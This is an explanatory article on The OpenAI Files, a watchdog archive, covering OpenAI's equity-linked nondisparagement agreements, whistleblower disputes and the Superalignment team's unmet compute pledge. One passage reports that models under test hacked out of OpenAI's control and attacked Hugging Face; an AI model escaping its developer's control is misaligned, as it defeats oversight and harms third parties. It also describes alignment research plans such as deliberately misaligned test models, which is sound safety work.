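# The OpenAI Files on transparency and safety culture at OpenAI

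## What the archive is and what it says about safety

The OpenAI Files is an online archive of evidence and criticism about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Two nonprofit watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure. In one of the archive's four parts, on transparency and safety, the groups allege that OpenAI used departing employees' equity to silence them, that it rushed its safety tests, and that its own staff described it as reckless and secretive.

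### OpenAI before the archive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was responsible for putting the mission ahead of investors' interests.

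In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" (Fortune, 2024). He returned after five days, because the vast majority of employees had threatened to quit. It is hard to say how much the dispute was about safety. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributes the firing to governance, and notes that the staff who wanted Altman back held equity that could be worth millions of dollars. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, particularly on AI safety.

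A year later OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to balance its shareholders' interests against a public benefit. The first version of the plan would have freed the company from the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, in a letter defending the restructuring, that the nonprofit would stay in control. The plan would still remove the caps on profit, and The OpenAI Files expresses doubt that the nonprofit would have much real control.

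### Who made it, and from what

Tyler Johnston, the founder and sole employee of the Midas Project, did most of the work. Johnston spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month turning it into a report, according to Field, in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The result is an interactive site of more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words. Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), puts the number of sources at more than 200, with testimony from dozens of former employees. The sources include corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and a great deal of journalism.

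*The OpenAI Files* (2025) quotes former executives on its front page. Each quotation comes from a magazine article or a post on X and links to the original, so readers can check this testimony, but it is not new evidence.

The OpenAI Files declares complete editorial independence and says it received no funding, direction or help from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, or from Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor. That statement rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it does not name the project's funders.

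Three of the four parts lie mostly outside the subject of safety. "Restructuring" covers the profit caps and the nonprofit's powers, "CEO Integrity" covers complaints about Altman at OpenAI and at two earlier companies, and "Conflicts of Interest" covers the outside investments of Altman and the board. The part on "Transparency & Safety" has three findings, in these words:

- "OpenAI coerced employees into signing highly restrictive NDAs threatening their vested equity"
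- "OpenAI has rushed safety evaluation processes"
- "OpenAI insiders described a culture of recklessness and secrecy"

The OpenAI Files reports that former employees bound by nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) risked losing all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they ever criticised OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI cut the time and resources for testing to meet product deadlines, and that employees accused the company of breaking its commitments and systematically discouraging people from raising concerns.

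The findings on exit agreements and testing are claims about what OpenAI did, while the finding on recklessness is a claim about what insiders said, so it can be true even if they were wrong.

### Four kinds of evidence

These findings are based on documents, testimony from named and anonymous sources, and the makers' own inferences.

Documents are the firmest evidence. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, writing for the news site Vox, reported having seen OpenAI's exit agreement. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone with the text can check this without relying on someone's memory or motives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents Piper's report alongside Altman's reply that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. Both statements can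 be true, because the agreement is good evidence of a threat but doesn't show whether OpenAI carried it out.

The archive's named sources include Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than humans. On leaving in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a position to know how the company treated his team, and he put his reputation behind the remark. He also went to work for Anthropic, a competitor, as Nolan notes. His word should count for a lot on the Superalignment team and for less on parts of the company he did not run. The front page also quotes Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, both of whom doubted that Altman should lead the company to AGI. Their quotes come from Karen Hao's article in The Atlantic,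 so the reader depends on her reporting as well as on the speakers. They also concern Altman's fitness to lead, which bears only indirectly on safety testing.

Anonymous testimony is weaker still, and the charge that OpenAI rushed its testing relies on it. One employee told The Washington Post in 2024 that the company had planned a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Readers can conclude that at least one employee believed the process had failed, but they cannot tell whether that person ran the tests or only heard about them. They also cannot count the anonymous witnesses in a collection like this one, because unnamed employees quoted in two newspapers may be the same person.

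*The OpenAI Files* draws some conclusions of its own, although Johnston told Field that it was "an archival project" that left readers to draw theirs. The phrase "a culture of recklessness and secrecy" comes from a June 2024 New York Times report on a group of insiders that included nine current and former employees. In the report's opening lines, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* reprints, the reporter wrote that this was what the insiders "say" the culture is. The front page of *The OpenAI Files* uses the same words as a heading without attributing them to the insiders, above a sentence stating that the evidence suggests OpenAI is avoiding transparency and giving safety a lower priority. That may be right, but a reader can accept every quotation in the archive without accepting that conclusion.

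### What a compilation adds

Nolan observed that media outlets had already published much of the archive's material. The complaints had also reached Congress. In August 2024, ten months before the archive appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI put profit first and kept workers from voicing concerns. They quoted the same kind of press coverage and asked the company for information.

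Still, putting documents side by side can show what no single article does. On its front page, The OpenAI Files quotes a statement from March 2019, in which OpenAI said it had designed its structure to put the mission ahead of returns for investors. Next to it is a statement from December 2024, in which OpenAI described a structure that would balance the two. Neither statement was remarkable when it came out, but together they document a change of position in the company's own words. Complaints from different people in different years are also more informative together, because a series of resignations is harder to explain as personal quarrels than a single one.

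The archive's contents were chosen by an advocacy group, which was not neutral. Tech Oversight Project announced the archive with a statement by its executive director, Sacha Haworth, that OpenAI's leaders were "putting lives at risk". People who were content at OpenAI, or who saw a safety test go well, had little reason to write an open letter, so they hardly appear in the archive. The front page quotes Vox on the exit agreement but omits Altman's reply. The archive may also leave out criticism, because former employees who had promised never to criticise OpenAI would be missing, as would current employees with equity to protect. The archive alone doesn't show whether more supporters or more critics are missing.

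The archive also doesn't compare OpenAI with other companies. Alicia Shapiro, who wrote *'OpenAI Files' Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI* with help from ChatGPT, asks why Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta should escape the same scrutiny. Part of her answer is that OpenAI's lapses count for more because it had claimed the moral high ground. That is a fair reason to choose OpenAI as a subject, but readers still can't tell from the archive whether OpenAI was more careless than its rivals or simply had more people willing to talk about it.

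### The proposed reforms

The OpenAI Files closes with a "Vision for Change" under three headings: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. Safety falls mainly under the first, which calls for an organisation that makes decisions carefully, manages risks and keeps its commitments. The second calls for careful vetting of leaders, integrity and attention to conflicts of interest. The press release asks more concretely that OpenAI keep its profit caps, put its mission first, and accept oversight strong enough to hold it to its past promises. The profit caps matter for safety because delaying a launch for more testing costs more when there is no limit on what the launch can earn, and the archive criticises OpenAI for already putting launches ahead of responsible development.

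OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025 and removed the profit caps. The critics got part of what they wanted on oversight. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) examines one by one. (Its writers work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, two advocacy groups that have criticised OpenAI throughout.) Directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back.

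The committee has used this power, but the public does not know when or why. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The two boards also have nearly the same members. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, and by the count in *OpenAI Report Card*, two of its 11 members now do not also sit on the company's board. Under the original structure, the nonprofit would have governed AGI once OpenAI had developed it, but in a point-by-point comparison, Not For Private Gain finds no such provision in the final deal.

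### Reception and the subpoena

OpenAI declined to comment on the archive to Field, and its representatives did not respond to Nolan. The launch coverage therefore carried no rebuttal of any particular finding, though OpenAI did not concede any of them by staying silent. The company had said more about its critics a month earlier, in its letter to California's attorney general. It accused Musk of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation" and said that it was talking more with nonprofit organisations, especially in the face of such detractors.

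*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on the evening of 19 August 2025 a man came to Johnston's door with subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. OpenAI had issued them in its court fight with Musk. It wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others. According to Futurism, Johnston later told an interviewer that the company had asked about every former employee the group had spoken to and what the group had said to them. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas around that time.

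OpenAI says it issued the subpoenas to find out who was behind its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, played them down as routine fact-finding, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). The Decoder reported that Kwon said Encode, which also received a subpoena, had taken Musk's side early on, and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the goal was transparency about who funded these groups and whether the funders held stakes in rival companies.

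The recipients saw this as intimidation. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to frighten its critics and imply that Musk was backing all of them. Johnston called it "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address and had questions for him.

OpenAI had some grounds for asking. Musk was suing it and owned a competitor, and a declaration of independence on a website is not sworn evidence. Some of its suspicions had little basis, however. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suspected that another group had ties to Musk partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a firm called Tesla Place, LLC. The breadth of the demand is harder to defend, because a list of donors would have shown who paid for the archive. OpenAI could answer that hidden coordination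 shows up in correspondence and not in donor lists. But its demand also covered conversations with former employees, whom the archive describes as afraid to speak, and gave them a reason not to contact Johnston, whatever OpenAI intended.

Johnston went on to make claims that a regulator can test against a published plan, which nobody can do with a charge about culture. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken a California law, SB 53, when it released a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without extra safeguards that its own safety plan required. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. In September the group also alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026).

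## Exit agreements, equity and the right to warn

The archive's claim about exit agreements is its easiest to check, because Vox obtained the documents and published many of them. They contain several threats, one of which a departing employee received only after he had refused to sign.

### How the agreement worked

OpenAI's staff received much of their pay as equity, which they considered theirs once it had vested. Departing employees received a separation letter that, according to Vox, required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

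A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. OpenAI's version also contained a nondisparagement clause, the lifelong ban on criticism that Piper had reported. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 online post, reproduces the wording, which covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" meant to harm the company's reputation. Disparaging statements, unlike defamatory ones, can be true. Another clause bound signers to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain why they were silent. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for any resulting damage to OpenAI, without limit. In return, employees kept equity they had already earned.

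The separation letter set a period of sixty days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and learned by email that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

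OpenAI's authority for all this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages staff equity. Under these documents, former employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The company could also reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could decide who took part in tender offers, which are occasional opportunities for staff of a private company to sell their shares.

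OpenAI could shut former employees out of tender offers and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity. When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, the company stopped mentioning cancellation and told him in writing that he would be excluded from future tender offers. Asked about this, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which leaves unclear what happens to those who refuse to sign.

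### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. His equity was worth roughly $2 million. He later wrote on X that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose the equity after 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more to them than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

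Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that he had to surrender the money, but by the end of May he had confirmed that he still held the equity. OpenAI can therefore say that it did not carry out the threat in his case. But it did not promise to leave such equity alone until after Piper's article appeared, and nobody can know what it would have done at the end of the 60 days without the publicity.

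### May 2024

Piper's first report came out on 17 May, the week Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. After publication, OpenAI told Piper in a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

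Altman posted an apology the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. Vox published its second report, with the documents, on 22 May.

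OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May to say that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also released them from the nondisparagement clause, unless it was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

Some letters released people outright, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One signatory pointed out in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Another, who had left before equity was involved, realised that he could criticise OpenAI but still could not mention the agreement, and he had to ask the company for permission to say it had released him. The post estimated that more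 than 500 people might have signed and found only five who had publicly reported being released, but that gap probably overstates how many remained bound. Piper replied in another online discussion that most of those who received the message had not commented on it, and that she knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not received it, apart from those with mutual agreements.

### Whether "coerced" is fair, and what Altman knew

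*The OpenAI Files* and Tech Oversight (2025) describe the same conduct in terms of varying strength. The archive's formal finding is that OpenAI "coerced" employees, its front page uses "pressured", and Tech Oversight refers to "threats to vested equity". The documents prove that OpenAI threatened employees' vested equity, and the emails about seven-day deadlines prove that it pressured them.

If everyone gives in to a threat, there is never any need to carry it out, so OpenAI's reply that it never took anything back doesn't answer the charge of coercion. OpenAI also threatened to take equity its staff already owned. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says the company offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he signed, and he refused. The equity had not yet vested, so OpenAI was offering to pay for his silence, which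 is a hard but ordinary bargain.

The word "coerced" also implies that employees signed because of the threat, and the evidence for that is mixed. A signatory who later worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had probably never occurred to her that OpenAI could claw back her equity, and that she could not recall financial penalties affecting her decisions. She kept to the agreement mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word. The term is fair for the people who asked for time or legal advice and got a warning about their equity. For the hundreds of others who may have signed, the threat was in the papers, but it is unknown how many signed because of it.

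Altman's denial is a separate matter. The papers that Vox obtained carried these signatures:

| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Sign a release within 60 days or lose vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong silence in return for equity already vested | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
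| Holding company's incorporation documents, 10 April 2023 | Power to cancel vested equity and to bar people from selling it | Sam Altman |

Altman signed the documents that made the threat possible, and all three signatures on that page are his, but he did not sign the papers that went to departing staff. His signatures prove that he approved the terms and had the chance to read them, but not that he did read them. Chief executives sign a great deal that their lawyers have drafted, and no published email or witness shows anyone explaining the clauses to him. Vox asked how the terms could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. His denial could be true, but it is hard to believe fully because the terms were so unusual and appeared in several passages. Kwon is in a weaker position because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence.

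### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and four other former OpenAI employees signed by name. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

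The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little, they wrote, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous may have no broken law to report. They asked companies to commit to four things:

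- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their equity
- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

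OpenAI had already given up most of its nondisparagement clauses by then, and had opened an anonymous hotline in April. In reply to the letter, it said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The fourth request drew the sharpest criticism, some of it from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the letter would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and warned that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The signatories had accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, but they did not say who would decide whether it had failed.

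Platformer complained instead that the letter and the interviews around it contained very little. Kokotajlo described only one specific incident to The New York Times, in which some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer granted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. The METR employee's comments support that explanation. She pointed out that a nondisclosure agreement already forbids any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so the nondisparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism based on public facts. If so, the May 2024 release left the larger restriction in place. Still, outsiders could not tell whether a signatory was forbidden to give details or had none to give. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had nothing in particular to warn about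 and had signed on principle.

### The complaint to the SEC

Meanwhile, OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in June 2024. They followed it in July with a letter to the commission's chair, which The Washington Post (2024) obtained. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. It also alleged that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every such agreement and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

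Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August and asked for answers by 15 August on whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many requests to speak to federal authorities it had received from employees since 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. The question about employees' requests was the most important, because the answer would have shown whether the consent rule had ever stopped anyone. Altman replied on X that in May OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. But Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Grassley's staff had asked for records twice in July and had not yet received them.

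No outcome of either inquiry is publicly known. The whistleblowers' lawyer said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker that month under the rule the whistleblowers had cited, over separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower rewards. But the rule protects people who report possible breaches of securities law, so even a successful case against OpenAI would have done little for an employee worried that a model was unsafe.

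### Law and company policy since 2024

California has partly filled this gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. OpenAI now tells staff in its policy that they can use the state attorney general's hotline to report breaches of that law, or "potentially catastrophic safety issues" whether or not they involve a breach. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a proposal. Whistleblower Network News, which covered the SEC complaint in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), is running a petition for Congress to pass it.

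OpenAI (2026) published the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm. The list of reportable matters in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) described AI safety in terms of violations of law or company policy, so the revision is closer to what the June 2024 letter asked for. Under the current policy, staff may report to any regulator, law enforcement agency or legislature without telling OpenAI first, and retaliation against them is forbidden.

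OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which checks with experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may refer the concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already handling it. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. That is defensible, since safety disputes often depend on judgement and may not involve wrongdoing, but an employee who thinks the right people are making a dangerous decision may be unable to take the concern further through this procedure.

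Two of the letter's requests remain largely unmet. Outside the company, the policy covers reports only to public bodies, not to an independent expert organisation. When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees still could not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

It is also doubtful that an employee could enforce the policy. AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers in AI, warns that internal policies create no legal rights unless they say so explicitly, and that standard US employment contracts usually leave management free to act as it likes. It also cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going outside, because if most whistleblowers go to their employer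 first, they will make up most of the cases even when the risk is the same.

### The firings of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

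The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of a July incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that AI models OpenAI was testing had hacked their way out of its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting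 and had asked for that access to be removed. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Their account is far more detailed than OpenAI's, but it still gives only one side. The letter says that OpenAI was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. That makes sudden dismissal look harsh, and also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a given message to METR was allowed. The Raising Concerns Policy would not have settled this, since it counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct and METR is not a public authority.

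The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but it did not. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR as one of four outside groups that will assess its work from inside the company, though OpenAI can redact confidential information from what they publish.

The part of the letter most relevant to the archive describes OpenAI before that week. The three write that until then they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. The three had just been fired and had little reason to flatter OpenAI, so their account partly counts against the archive's finding on recklessness and secrecy. But the letter was a plea to restore that openness,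 which gave them some reason to describe it favourably. Wang, who interned at OpenAI in 2019, returned only in 2025, while the insiders quoted in the archive were describing the company in 2024 and earlier. Aschenbrenner gives a very different account of that period, saying that he got an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information.

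## The Superalignment team and its computing pledge

Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike were both members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023 and disbanded ten months later. Much of the argument since then has been about culture, which is hard to measure. But OpenAI had also promised the team's work a specific share of its compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Because the share was specific, outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

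### A four-year project

OpenAI trained its models to behave well using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI argued that this would fail for AI much smarter than humans, because people could not reliably judge what it did. The company admitted that it had no other way to control such a system. It thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problem.

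The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI would train this automated researcher using other AI systems to help judge tasks too difficult for people. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods caught them. The plan needed a lot of computing power, so the team's share of the chips mattered as much as its staff.

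Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. Leike wrote in a post that most of the company's earlier alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The team had about 25 members when it closed, according to Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Other staff handled the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

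In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for the humans who would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### What 20% could mean

OpenAI promised that over the following four years it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the company never set clear metrics for calculating this or told the team which of several meanings it intended.

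Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. The promise could then have meant any of these schedules:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The most generous schedule gives the work four times as much computing as the other two. The gap is wider in the first year, when the team could expect 20, 5 or 2 units, depending on the schedule.

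The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of what it bought later. If its capacity grew from 100 units a year to 500, a steady 20 units a year would be 4% of the total. At 1,000 units, it would be 2%, and the 5-unit schedule would be 0.5%. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise as worded while alignment received a very small share of its compute.

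Another loophole is that OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the Superalignment team, which it called its "chief basic research bet" while expecting many other teams to contribute. Later accounts often omit this detail. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a pledge of 20% of the company's computing resources to the team, which changes both who receives the compute and what the 20% is measured against.

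At the time, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and The New Yorker later estimated that the promised compute could be worth more than a billion dollars.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements then put at risk. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could request "flex" capacity. According to these sources, managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply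 to Kahn.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever had voted to fire Altman. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the board crisis can't have started the shortage, and OpenAI was falling short of its promise while Sutskever, one of its co-founders, was still there to defend it. Both accounts may be partly true if the shortage existed from the start and worsened after the crisis.

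In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered the same day in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had 1 to 2% of the company's compute, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes that.

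These figures rule out the most generous reading, under which the team would have received 20 units a year, or 20% of the July 2023 compute. Kahn's sources compared the team's allocation with exactly that amount. The 5-unit schedule is harder to judge because The New Yorker's percentage is a share of the company's compute, which may have grown. If the total was still 100 units, the team had only 1 or 2. If it had reached 500, the team had 5 to 10, and OpenAI was on schedule. Old chips would count for less if compute is measured by the work they do rather than the number of chips. If OpenAI had promised to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, no figure from the first ten months could show that it had broken its promise.

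But OpenAI does not seem to have defended itself this way. The New Yorker reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute later, she could have told him to wait. The remark is a magazine's account of a private conversation, but it is more damaging than the percentages because it suggests that a senior executive did not think the company could keep its promise.

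All these sources had reason to want more compute for alignment, and the two publications' sources may overlap, but Leike complained about compute under his own name. There is good evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as most readers would have understood it, but the evidence is inconclusive on the narrower readings. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing how much compute it allocated, including any that other teams used on the same problem.

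### The departures

Aschenbrenner was the first to leave, in April 2024. He says he was fired over a security memo, which followed an intrusion that OpenAI had not disclosed to the public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, without reaching the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board, but not the FBI. OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined, and that his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Neither side disputes that OpenAI did not tell the public about the intrusion. Because his complaint was about theft, his dismissal is poor evidence about the computing pledge.

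Sutskever then left in May. The clearest evidence of his views is in memos he compiled before the board crisis, in which he concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". That helps explain why he voted to fire Altman, but it is an inference that he left six months later for the same reason. He also had other reasons to leave after trying and failing to remove his chief executive.

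Leike resigned the same week, explaining that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". After he resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

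Lawfare's commentators thought the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's posts give that view some support, but he made the milder charge that OpenAI had the wrong priorities. The team had also lost both its leaders within days, and companies often break up teams when that happens.

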